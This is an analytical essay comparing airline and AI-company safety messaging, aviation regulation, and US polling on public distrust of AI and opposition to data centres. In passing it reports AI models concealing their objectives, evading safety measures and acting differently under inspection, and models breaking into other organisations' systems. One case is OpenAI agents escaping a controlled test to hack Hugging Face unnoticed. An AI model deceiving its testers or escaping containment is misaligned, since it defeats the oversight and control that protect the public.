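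The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), which represents the airlines, lists 51 accidents that year against ICAO's 85, and leaves out minor damage. But it lists eight fatal accidents, twice as many as ICAO. The two bodies cover somewhat different flights, but their death tolls are close, with IATA counting 394 deaths on board. IATA also finds that fatal accidents have become rarer, from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–25. Over the last five years, though, African airlines had about fifty times as many accidents per flight as North Asian airlines.

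Nobody can give a figure like this for AI. Some of its harms have already happened, such as cyberattacks in which criminals used AI to find weaknesses and write malware. Others, such as lost jobs, are hard to separate from other changes in the economy. The harms that Amodei fears most haven't happened. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Another person at Anthropic put the odds of extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Both estimates are personal judgements rather than rates calculated from past disasters.

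The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence against them. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe had been 50% for the past four years, the world would still have had a 1 in 16 chance of getting through unharmed. Today's models are also far more capable than those of four years ago, which makes those years even less informative. By comparison, IATA's rate for 2021–25 is based on more than 170 million flights and about 30 fatal accidents. Sceptics can fairly reply that nobody should panic over a number that nobody can check, but they have no better number to offer.

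If an airline's chief executive never mentions crashes, anyone curious can still look up the crash record, and his opinion would add little to it. There is little evidence about AI's dangers, and an AI executive's opinion is part of it because he has seen models and test results that outsiders haven't.

### What airlines tell other people

Airlines can say little about safety in their advertisements because they and others say so much about it elsewhere. In 1989 their publicists left the safety figures to the government. Those figures come from a system with several stages, and the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) describes many of those stages. President Clinton set up the Commission in 1996, after a TWA airliner exploded, and Vice President Al Gore chaired it.

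Before an aircraft carries passengers, the FAA certifies its design, the airline that flies it and the workshops that repair it. Once the aircraft is in service, the airline has to keep checking whether its maintenance works, and FAA inspectors make both regular and random visits.

Inspectors can't see most of what happens in a cockpit. If a pilot lines up with the wrong runway and corrects the mistake in time, perhaps only he and his co-pilot know. Their account could show whether other pilots are making the same mistake, but they will keep quiet if they could lose their jobs or be penalized for reporting it. Companies also hold back if a report could reveal trade secrets or expose them to lawsuits. The Commission therefore thought that people would report their own errors only if the law protected the information. Congress had recently allowed the FAA to keep some voluntarily supplied safety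 data from the public, and the Commission wanted the agency to check, a year after the new rules took effect, whether this was enough. It also asked for a law to protect employees who report violations. Delta Air Lines now uses employees' reports, along with audits during storms, to improve how it de-ices aircraft.

If an aircraft crashes anyway, Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, requires a government to investigate and publish a report. Other airlines can then learn from the accident. Sometimes a manufacturer acts before it has to. In January 1997, Vice President Gore announced that Boeing had worked out with government agencies how to modify the rudders of hundreds of its 737s. The Commission expected Boeing to modify many of the planes before the government could have written a rule requiring it.

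Parts of this system are weak. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 as the treaty requires, and only 19% in Africa. In 2025, countries averaged 69% in ICAO's audits of how well they oversee safety. The FAA's inspectors had passed Pan Am's security before Lockerbie, so airlines' silence about danger in their advertisements is harmless only if the regulator is doing its job. Still, IATA is the airlines' own trade association, and it complains about the missing reports and wants governments to publish more about crashes.

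Confidential reporting gives Gioino some support, because a company can be frank about danger privately, and publicity can even make people less frank. The Commission also quotes Robert Crandall of American Airlines, who had offered in 1991 to compete on safety: "We would like the public to take safety and security as a given." That fits Gioino's view. But Crandall added that getting there would take change, and the Commission used his words to introduce a long list of reforms, including a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years.

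### What AI companies have to tell

American AI companies are subject to only a few parts of such a system. Amodei, in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists three state laws that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He describes them as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical safety incidents. Congress had passed no equivalent when Kahn wrote about the subject in August.

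| Stage | Airlines | Frontier AI companies in the United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone uses the product | The FAA certifies the aircraft, the airline and the repair workshops | Some states make companies disclose their own tests; no federal law demands an outside one |
| While people use it | Inspectors visit, and the law protects people who report their own errors | Some states make companies report critical incidents |
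| After a disaster | A treaty obliges governments to investigate and publish | No treaty does |

Amodei wants to fill the gaps with rules modelled on those of the FAA, the airlines' regulator. Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, and companies would have to report incidents promptly. The tester could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. In August he endorsed a central regulator like FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026).

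Amodei and Gioino both think AI companies should learn from aviation, though she is thinking of how airlines advertise and he of how they are inspected. The two lessons are compatible. If a trusted regulator tested models and published the results, worried people could consult those, and Anthropic could leave AI's dangers out of its advertisements without keeping the public uninformed. At present, if AI companies stopped discussing the dangers, the public would have to rely on academics, journalists and former employees, most of whom can't examine an unreleased model. Anthropic has offered outside evaluators some access, but it could withdraw that offer.

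Testing may also work less well on AI models than on aircraft, because a model, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when it is being inspected. Nolan reports that Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares, published in October, that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended "may decline as a result". A regulator could therefore approve a dangerous model in good faith. People might then be worse off than if nobody had vouched for it, much as Pan Am's passengers were when they believed in Alert.

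### A DMV for AI?

Sacks thinks such a regulator would do great damage. He calls it "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts that models would wait a long time for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, caught up or pulled ahead. He also disagrees with Amodei about who should hold powerful AI. Sacks says Amodei believes it is "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize".

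Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. He repeats a joke by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer rules to follow than someone selling sandwiches in San Francisco, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn grants that the rules are probably easier for big chains to follow than for small restaurants, but he thinks the public is better off with food safety laws than without them. He says the same about licensing drivers and inspecting cars.

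His example is good evidence that regulation needn't kill competition, but it doesn't address Sacks's worry about speed, because a sandwich shop in San Francisco isn't competing with one in Shanghai. Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content, but labelling delays a product much less than safety testing would. His Cold War example is better, because the United States was competing with a hostile superpower in a dangerous technology and won while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly.

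Aviation would have been a better example than restaurants, and it supports both sides in part. Sixty new airlines started flying in the United States between 1992 and early 1997, though the FAA had to certify all of them, and more people flew worldwide in 2025 than ever before. But United Airlines tells its investors that it gets substantially all its aircraft from two companies, Boeing and Airbus, and that slow certification of new models could delay deliveries. Certification is probably not the main reason there are only two, since an airliner is very expensive to develop under any rules. A frontier AI model is also very expensive, and Amodei argues that the need for computing power concentrates the industry whatever the government does.

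Sacks could find his best evidence in the Commission's report. By 1997 the FAA had been working for more than eight years on a standard for protecting aircraft electronics from the electromagnetic fields of television masts, radars and phones, and in the meantime it had to set special conditions for one aircraft after another. Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A standard that took eight years would be useless for such models. Amodei himself accepts part of the objection, saying that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions and that a detailed AI law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks.

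### People who never bought a ticket

Someone who thinks flying is too risky can choose not to fly, but AI could harm people who have never used it, such as a clerk whose employer replaces her with software, or a family whose hospital has its computers disabled by an AI-assisted attack. In the worst case it could harm everyone, and no individual could avoid that by refusing to use AI.

Aircraft kill bystanders too. The Lockerbie bomb killed 11 people on the ground, and Flight Safety Foundation reports that 19 died on the ground when an Air India flight crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025. People on the ground made up about 4% of the dead at Lockerbie and 7% at Ahmedabad. On 11 September 2001, when hijackers used airliners as weapons, most of the dead were on the ground. *Nearly 25 years after 9/11, here's how terrorist attacks transformed airport security* (Yamat, 2026) reports that Congress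 that November gave the screening of passengers and bags to a new federal agency and required stronger cockpit doors and an explosives check for every checked bag. The people in the towers had not chosen to fly, so no airline could have protected them by keeping its passengers calm.

Congress acted only after the September 11 attacks, and some of the rules took far longer. New airliners have had to carry a second barrier in front of the cockpit only since August 2026. Amodei is asking for rules before the worst has happened, and aviation security has few precedents for that. This history suggests the rules will be hard to get, but also that waiting for a disaster can do great harm.

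A company's own profits are a poor guide to what it should tell bystanders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning costs a company $1 billion and leads to a law that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. On average the law saves $5 billion. If the company would have borne 1% of the disaster's cost, its share of the saving is $50 million. The company loses $950 million by speaking out, while everyone together, including the company, gains $4 billion. An adviser who looked only at the company's sales would tell it to keep quiet. The result depends on the warning leading to a law and on the law working, and Baker doubts at least the first.

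The company's share of the loss could well be small. Nolan reports that Anthropic said in its filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If neither the company nor its insurers can pay, the victims bear most of the loss. Airlines also tell investors that a crash could cost more than their insurance covers, but they don't suggest that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

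Amodei says he has warned about job losses so that governments and companies can prepare, and that he isn't trying to be a "prophet of doom". In his essay, he asks for better statistics on jobs that AI displaces, wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. By his standard, a warning that led Congress to pass wage insurance would be a success even if it lost Anthropic some customers, though Gioino's standard would make it a failure.

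His standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because people have to know what he wants them to do. People who fear for their jobs may campaign against the nearest data centre, which helps neither them nor Anthropic. Amodei describes hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. If so, some people have understood the danger but not the remedy, and clearer warnings would emphasize the wage insurance more.

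### What both industries tell investors

American law requires any company that sells shares to the public, whether an airline or an AI company, to describe the risks that could hurt investors. The first risk in Delta Air Lines' *2025 Form 10-K*, its annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, is a serious accident. Delta adds that a crash at another airline could also make travellers reluctant to fly with Delta. United gives a similar warning, but reassures investors that the FAA reviewed its safety oversight in 2024 and found no significant problems.

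Anthropic's filing, made public on 26 October 2026, contains almost the same idea. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models did not cause it. The airlines kept up a united front in 1938 for much the same reason.

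Anthropic's filing goes much further than the airlines' reports, though. Delta describes how a crash could harm the company, while Anthropic also says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic also discloses that four of its models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during security tests.

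Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they are too tame. He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound as much like a normal business as possible. Both can be right, since Mills is comparing the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz is comparing it with what many people in AI safety believe. The length of the risk section proves little either way, since lawyers put every risk they can think of into these documents, partly because a shareholder can't easily sue over a danger the company described in advance.

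The filing does show that Amodei could hardly follow Gioino's advice. Few passengers read Delta's annual report, so Delta can discuss crashes there and leave them out of its advertisements. But the Associated Press, Axios and Fortune all covered Anthropic's risks on the day its filing came out. If Amodei had stopped mentioning catastrophe in late August, the filing would have put the subject back in the headlines nine weeks later, along with the question of why he had gone quiet.

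Airlines still use the word "safety" outside advertising. Delta Air Lines' *Delta Difference 2025 Report*, written for employees, customers and investors, has a passage headed "Safety First, Always".

### Where the comparison holds

Gioino is right that both industries have to deal with dread. Air crashes are very rare, yet everyone hears about them. Mary Schiavo, an aviation disaster lawyer interviewed by Yamat, says attacks on aviation have a much greater impact than attacks on anything else because aviation "commands the attention of the world". An AI disaster would probably get as much attention. People also have little control over either technology. A passenger can't take over from the pilot, and most people have no say in what an AI company builds, so a frightening image may make them worry about something they can't change.

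This counts against Anthropic's television advertisement more than against Amodei's essays, because Amodei at least tells frightened readers which laws to support. The advertisement opens on a burning house, then shows facial recognition, a person sleeping on a city street, and rows of tombstones. In the 1930s, an airline's advertising manager wouldn't allow even a mountain to be shown.

AI companies and airlines also both fear a rival's failure. That fear is a reason for every company to avoid the subject, as the airlines did, but also a reason to make sure that rivals are careful, because silence won't prevent their accidents. Airlines have done this too, through a safety audit run by IATA. The airlines that have passed it had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for the rest. Careful airlines may be more willing to undergo an audit, so the gap doesn't prove that the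 audit prevents accidents. But any AI company that believes what Anthropic told its investors has a selfish reason to want its competitors inspected.

### Cigarettes and opioids

In a November 2025 interview with Anderson Cooper on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, Amodei said that AI companies could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew their products were dangerous and didn't talk about it. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that Amodei also told Cooper he didn't think a few AI leaders, himself included, should be in charge of the technology's future.

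His comparison shares some faults with Gioino's. He uses the tobacco industry's lies as an argument against silence, much as she uses Pan Am's broken promises as an argument against talking. The cigarette companies did more than keep quiet. In 1954 they told Americans in newspaper advertisements that they believed their products were not injurious to health, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had deceived the public for decades. The company behind the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleadingly marketing it as less addictive than other opioids. An AI company that left the subject of extinction to other people would be doing something much less serious than giving false reassurances like these.

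The cigarette companies also had evidence that their customers lacked. Scientists outside the AI industry have published general fears like Amodei's for years, but outsiders can't know how an unreleased model behaved in its tests, or what went wrong inside the company last month. The comparison with tobacco is a strong argument for publishing that information, but a much weaker one for repeating in interviews that AI might destroy humanity.

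Smoking was also already killing many people, and researchers could count the deaths. If Amodei's worst fears turn out to be wrong, his warnings will have alarmed people for nothing. A cigarette company that told the truth in 1954 would not have run that risk.

As business advice, the comparison with cigarette companies may even favour Gioino. Those companies denied the danger and kept making money for decades, and the lawsuits they eventually faced did not put them out of business. Amodei can use their example to show that hiding a danger is wrong, but it is poor evidence that hiding one is unprofitable.

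They also raise a harder question for him, which is whether admitting a danger is enough if a company keeps selling the product. Suppose a cigarette company had admitted in 1954 that smoking causes cancer but kept selling as many cigarettes as it could. Some smokers would have quit, and the company would have been more honest than its competitors, but it would still have been selling cigarettes that killed many of those who didn't. Anthropic tells investors that its models may improve faster than it can develop safety measures for them, and it is still building more powerful ones.

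## Did warnings from AI leaders cause the public's distrust?

Baker thinks that warnings like Amodei's helped turn Americans against AI, while Amodei thinks that other causes matter more. Gioino cites polls by Gallup, Pew Research Center and Quinnipiac University as evidence that the public is souring on AI. All three pollsters found people wary of AI, but the results she cites don't show why, and she misread one of them.

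### The polls behind Fortune's figures

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, supports Gioino's reading of it. Among adults under 30, 47% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Among all adults, the figure rose from 31% to 39%, but it had been 40% in 2023, so opinion had improved before it worsened. Most adults, 52%, thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good.

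Gioino also cites Gallup's finding that trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 31% to 27%, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the question as "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Respondents may be thinking of a bank or an insurer rather than the companies that build AI.

Gioino's Pew figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults. In it, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 16% expected it to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years. Gioino reports this accurately, but only 40% expected a negative effect. Another 31% expected good and bad in equal measure, and 13% weren't sure. The 16% is also not a sign of a recent collapse in optimism. In a 2024 Pew survey mentioned by The Next Web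 (2026), 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States.

Gioino misreads a Quinnipiac poll in writing that more than three-quarters of Americans trust AI only rarely or sometimes. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone survey that asked 1,397 adults how much of the time they could trust *the information generated by AI*. Of these, 49% answered "only some of the time" and 27% answered "hardly ever." A person who has caught a chatbot inventing a fact could sensibly answer "only some of the time" while admiring the company that made it. The two answers totaled 76%, compared with 75% a year earlier, so they are not evidence of a growing backlash.

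Gioino could have used a better figure from the same poll. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share who expected more good than harm fell by 4 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

Gallup's 39% is well below Quinnipiac's 55%, but Gallup let people say that the harm and the good were equal. Polls in the autumn differed in the same way. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. A month earlier, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% thought AI was having a negative effect and 11% a positive one, with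 the rest unsure or not answering. Comparing different pollsters' results over time can show a surge of hostility, or a recovery, that never happened, so only answers to the same question over time are much use here.

### Five years of the same question

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table below combines the results in its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) with the Gallup figures above.

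| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | | |
| 2022 | 38% | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to speak about AI's risks; AI leaders sign a statement on extinction |
| 2024 | 51% | | Senior safety researchers resign from OpenAI |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | Amodei predicts the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs |
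| 2026 | 52% | 39% | Amodei's essay on risks in January; OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face in July, after Pew's survey |

Almost all the increase in Pew's figure came between 2022 and 2023. Either the warnings or the release of ChatGPT could explain that timing, and an annual poll can't separate their effects. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT had come out six months earlier. Millions of people were trying it, and teachers were discovering that it could write their pupils' essays.

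Amodei's best-known warnings came later, in 2025 and 2026, and Pew's figure barely changed over those years. Baker could reply that people would otherwise have got used to AI and become less concerned, as they seemed to be doing in Gallup's surveys until 2025. That may be true, but it would mean that the warnings kept concern from falling, not that they raised it.

Although the total was flat, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The fall among older adults makes it unlikely that Amodei's interviews alarmed the country in general. They may have alarmed young people, who had the most reason to worry about his jobs prediction because it was about entry-level work. But young people were also the ones applying for those jobs, and could have become worried without him.

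Baker's argument best fits the timing of Quinnipiac's results on jobs. In April 2025, 56% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. Amodei made his prediction the following month, and by March 2026 the figure was 70%. Gallup found a smaller rise in the share expecting fewer jobs, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. That share had already been 75% before 2025, so most Americans expected AI to reduce jobs well before Amodei's prediction.

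Even a perfect match between warnings and worry would not show that the warnings caused the worry, because better AI may have caused both. Amodei predicted job losses because he saw models getting better at office work, and other people could see this too. Over the same eleven months, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and in March 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

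Public worry can also be what gives warnings an audience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares several resignations by AI safety researchers who said much the same thing. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million in two days. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg argues that Coxon's post spread so widely because many people were by then already angry about data centres. He also suggests an *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated, whether or not it is true. In a cascade, warnings would cause further worry, but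 which warning starts it can be largely a matter of chance.

### How many people had heard of Amodei?

Amodei's warnings could only put off the people they reached, and until the summer of 2026 many Americans didn't know who he was. In April, 50% of the 2,000 adults surveyed for Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) were not familiar with him, and another 24% had no view of him either way. 13% viewed him unfavourably and 12% favourably. Sam Altman was better known and less liked, with 31% unfamiliar with him and 28% viewing him unfavourably, according to Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026).

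Anthropic was about as little known as its chief executive. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) gave 2,187 registered voters a list of companies in March and asked which they had heard of. For Anthropic the figure was 47%, and for OpenAI it was 74%. The list included an invented company, Moros, which only 1.8% claimed to have heard of, so people weren't ticking names at random. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% had heard of Claude and 90% had heard of ChatGPT.

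These figures make it hard to blame Amodei for most of the change. Gallup's measure of harm rose by 8 points among all adults. If only the half of the public who knew of him could react to what he said, 16 in every 100 of them would have had to change their minds because of him to account for the whole rise.

The calculation understates his possible effect on public distrust, because his warnings can reach people who don't know his name. Somebody who hears on the radio that "the head of an AI company" expects mass unemployment may remember the prediction and never learn who made it. The calculation also leaves out warnings by Altman, Hinton and others, some of whom are more famous than he is.

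It is also out of date. By late September, *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) was calling Amodei "the face of AI in America", and *Saturday Night Live* had just portrayed him as barely able to finish a sentence without saying AI would kill everyone. Baker's worry about how Amodei's image affects the industry is therefore more plausible for the future than for the period Baker was complaining about.

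Amodei seems to be the least trusted of the AI bosses in one August poll, but only by a small margin. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of people aged 18 to 34, in which more than three in four didn't trust him to act responsibly with AI. About 70% didn't trust Altman or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta either. Zuckerberg isn't known for predicting disaster, so if warnings were the main reason for distrusting an AI executive, the gap between him and Amodei should be much wider. Many respondents probably knew little about the executive they were judging and went by his job.

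Another way to test the effect of exposure is to compare people who have heard a lot about AI with people who have heard little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the figures for June and July.

| Group | Heard at least a moderate amount about AI | Expect AI's effect on the US to be negative |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users of AI | 91% | 29% |
| People who had not used it in the past month | 53% | 54% |
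| Aged 18 to 29 | 89% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 69% | 30% |

The age group that had heard the most about AI was the most pessimistic, but when people were grouped by how much they used AI, the group that had heard the most was the least pessimistic. Other factors could explain both results, since people who like AI use it more and young people differ from pensioners in many ways. Quinnipiac University found that people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely than those who knew hardly anything to be very concerned (50% against 31%), and also more likely to be excited (44% against 12%). Information about AI, including warnings, doesn't seem to push people in one direction.

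Many people don't depend on executives for their impression of AI. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked which technology first came to mind when AI was mentioned, about three in ten named chatbots and 4% gave a negative view of AI. Few people would have answered "extinction" to a question about technologies, but the most common picture of AI is evidently a product people have on their phones.

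### What a warning does to people who hear it

Researchers can test the effect of a warning by choosing at random who sees it, which polls can't do. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in total. Some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about the harm it already does, and some about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them much more.

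So warnings can raise worry, at least for a few minutes. Baker's argument also requires the worry to last and to turn into hostility towards AI companies. But a reader might become more worried and ask for stricter laws without thinking any worse of the company that gave the warning.

O'Keefe and Hoeken found an average correlation of 0.10 between the strength of a threat and persuasion, which is roughly the difference between 45 and 55 people in 100 agreeing with the message. If a warning had that effect on half the public and the effect never faded, national opinion would move by about 5 points, equal to a large part of the rise in Gallup's or Quinnipiac's figures. But the effect of a message usually fades, and people who accept that AI is dangerous haven't necessarily turned against the companies.

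September 2026 came close to a nationwide test of whether warnings cause distrust. Coxon's post appeared early in the month. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults over the four days to 20 September, 69% said they had followed reports that leading AI developers wanted slower progress and more oversight. No earlier warning from Amodei can have reached so many people so fast.

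The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, which, as Lange says, was the highest since the question was first asked in March. But the poll has a margin of error of 3 points, and if August's was similar, the true change could be between a fall of 1 point and a rise of 7. After an extraordinary month of warnings from inside the industry, opinion of AI got slightly worse or stayed where it was. In early October, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who held that view at 64%, compared with 63% in Pew's February poll. The comparison is rough because the pollsters differ, but the share would have been higher if the public had panicked.

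People did want what AI leaders called for in their warnings. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

However, the polls don't show that the warnings caused this. Quinnipiac found that 69% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI in April 2025, before Amodei's jobs prediction, and 74% said so in March 2026. Annenberg's figure went from 65% in early spring to 68% in the summer, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Most Americans already wanted more regulation before the most prominent warnings, so there were few people left to persuade.

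It is harder to tell whether the warnings reduced trust in the companies. In September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Baker would say that the companies' own staff caused this worry, but about six in ten Americans had already told Pew in February, long before Coxon's post, that they weren't confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

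### Data centres

Baker argues that warnings about AI make people hostile to it, and that this hostility leads them to oppose local data centres.

Annenberg's surveys are unusually good for testing the second step because they questioned mostly the same people twice. Of 1,330 adults who answered in February and March 2026, 1,241 answered again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. Yet over the same months, the share who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, a fall that could easily be chance.

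The comparison between users and non-users fits Baker's theory just as poorly. People who hadn't used AI in the past month were far more pessimistic about it than heavy users (54% against 29%), but only slightly more opposed to a local data centre (64% against 60%). Age fits his theory better, since young adults were both the most pessimistic about AI and the most opposed to data centres.

People who oppose data centres give practical reasons. Of those who opposed one in their community, 72% told Quinnipiac University that electricity costs were part of the reason, 64% said water use and 41% said noise. The interviewers offered only these three reasons, so nobody could choose fear of AI. Still, Lichtenberg mentions a separate Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% worried about rising electricity rates. Lichtenberg also reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the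 first quarter of 2026. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict it.

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count as reported by Political Wire, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B found one exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, and described opponents' complaints about utility bills, water and air pollution. People might make much the same complaints about a chemical plant, and its owner wouldn't usually attribute them to what a competitor had written.

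The timing partly supports Baker. Lichtenberg dates the turn in opinion on data centres to February and March 2026, shortly after Amodei's essay on AI's dangers, and Annenberg's first survey came too late to measure any earlier change. But half the country couldn't identify Amodei in April, so electricity bills are the more likely explanation.

This also counts against Amodei's suggestion that hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for economic worries about AI. If he were right, those worries should have grown along with the opposition, but Annenberg's general measure of pessimism did not rise.

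### Jobs, children and the break-in

The case that warnings changed public opinion is strongest on jobs. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that it might make their own obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reported that by June, half of Americans feared AI could eventually put them or someone in their household out of work. People who feel fairly safe in their own jobs but expect trouble for everyone else must have learned about that trouble outside their own work, perhaps from a laid-off friend, a news report about another company's cuts, or an AI executive.

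A survey by Anthropic suggests the same thing. It found that 70% of people who didn't use AI at all were worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. People who don't use AI have to rely more on what others say about it. But people may also avoid AI because they're afraid of it.

Differences by education also fit either explanation. In Anthropic's survey, Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job losses than those with only a high school education. Alvarez and colleagues found that the more educated group was also 26 points more likely to have heard of Anthropic. So the people most likely to have heard Amodei's prediction were more worried, as Baker would expect. But they also do the kind of work that AI does best, and would have noticed this without his prediction.

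Amodei's warnings explain little of the public's pessimism on other subjects. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas, and the worst results were for personal privacy, where 69% expected a negative effect, and children's safety online, with 61%. Jobs came third at 58%. Amodei's best-known warnings are about jobs, weapons, autocracy and loss of control, and parents have other sources for concerns about what chatbots might say to children. People frightened by talk of extinction may become more pessimistic about AI's other effects, but Annenberg's respondents were optimistic about medicine, so their pessimism doesn't extend to every area.

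Events also frightened people. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without either company noticing at first. In October, ABC News reported that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the highest figure for any risk in the poll. There is no matching figure from before July, so nobody can tell how much of this concern the break-in caused. It can't have caused the changes in Quinnipiac's March poll or Pew's June poll, which were both finished before it happened. The break-in may well have helped Coxon's post spread.

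In the same October poll, 65% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 33% that it would cause human extinction. Extinction is the only one of these dangers that nobody can have encountered in daily life, so people who rate the risk high must have got the idea from somewhere else, such as a scientist, an AI executive or a film. Warnings probably contributed more to this fear than to the other two, but it is the least common of the three.

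### Is it really a crisis of trust?

The decades-old distrust that Amodei blames does exist. In 1958 about three-quarters of Americans told pollsters that they trusted the federal government to do what was right always or most of the time. On Pew's long-running measure, the figure has not been above 30% since 2007. In the Bentley survey, 74% didn't trust the federal government to act in society's interest, and 80% thought businesses had raised prices more than necessary to increase their profits. People who believe that about businesses in general are likely to suspect AI companies too.

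Quinnipiac University (2026) asked the most direct question about this suspicion: whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent respondents' interests. Only 5% said yes in both 2025 and 2026. The share who said no rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%. This strongly supports Amodei, because as people learned more about who was building AI, or thought they had, they decided that it wasn't being built for their benefit.

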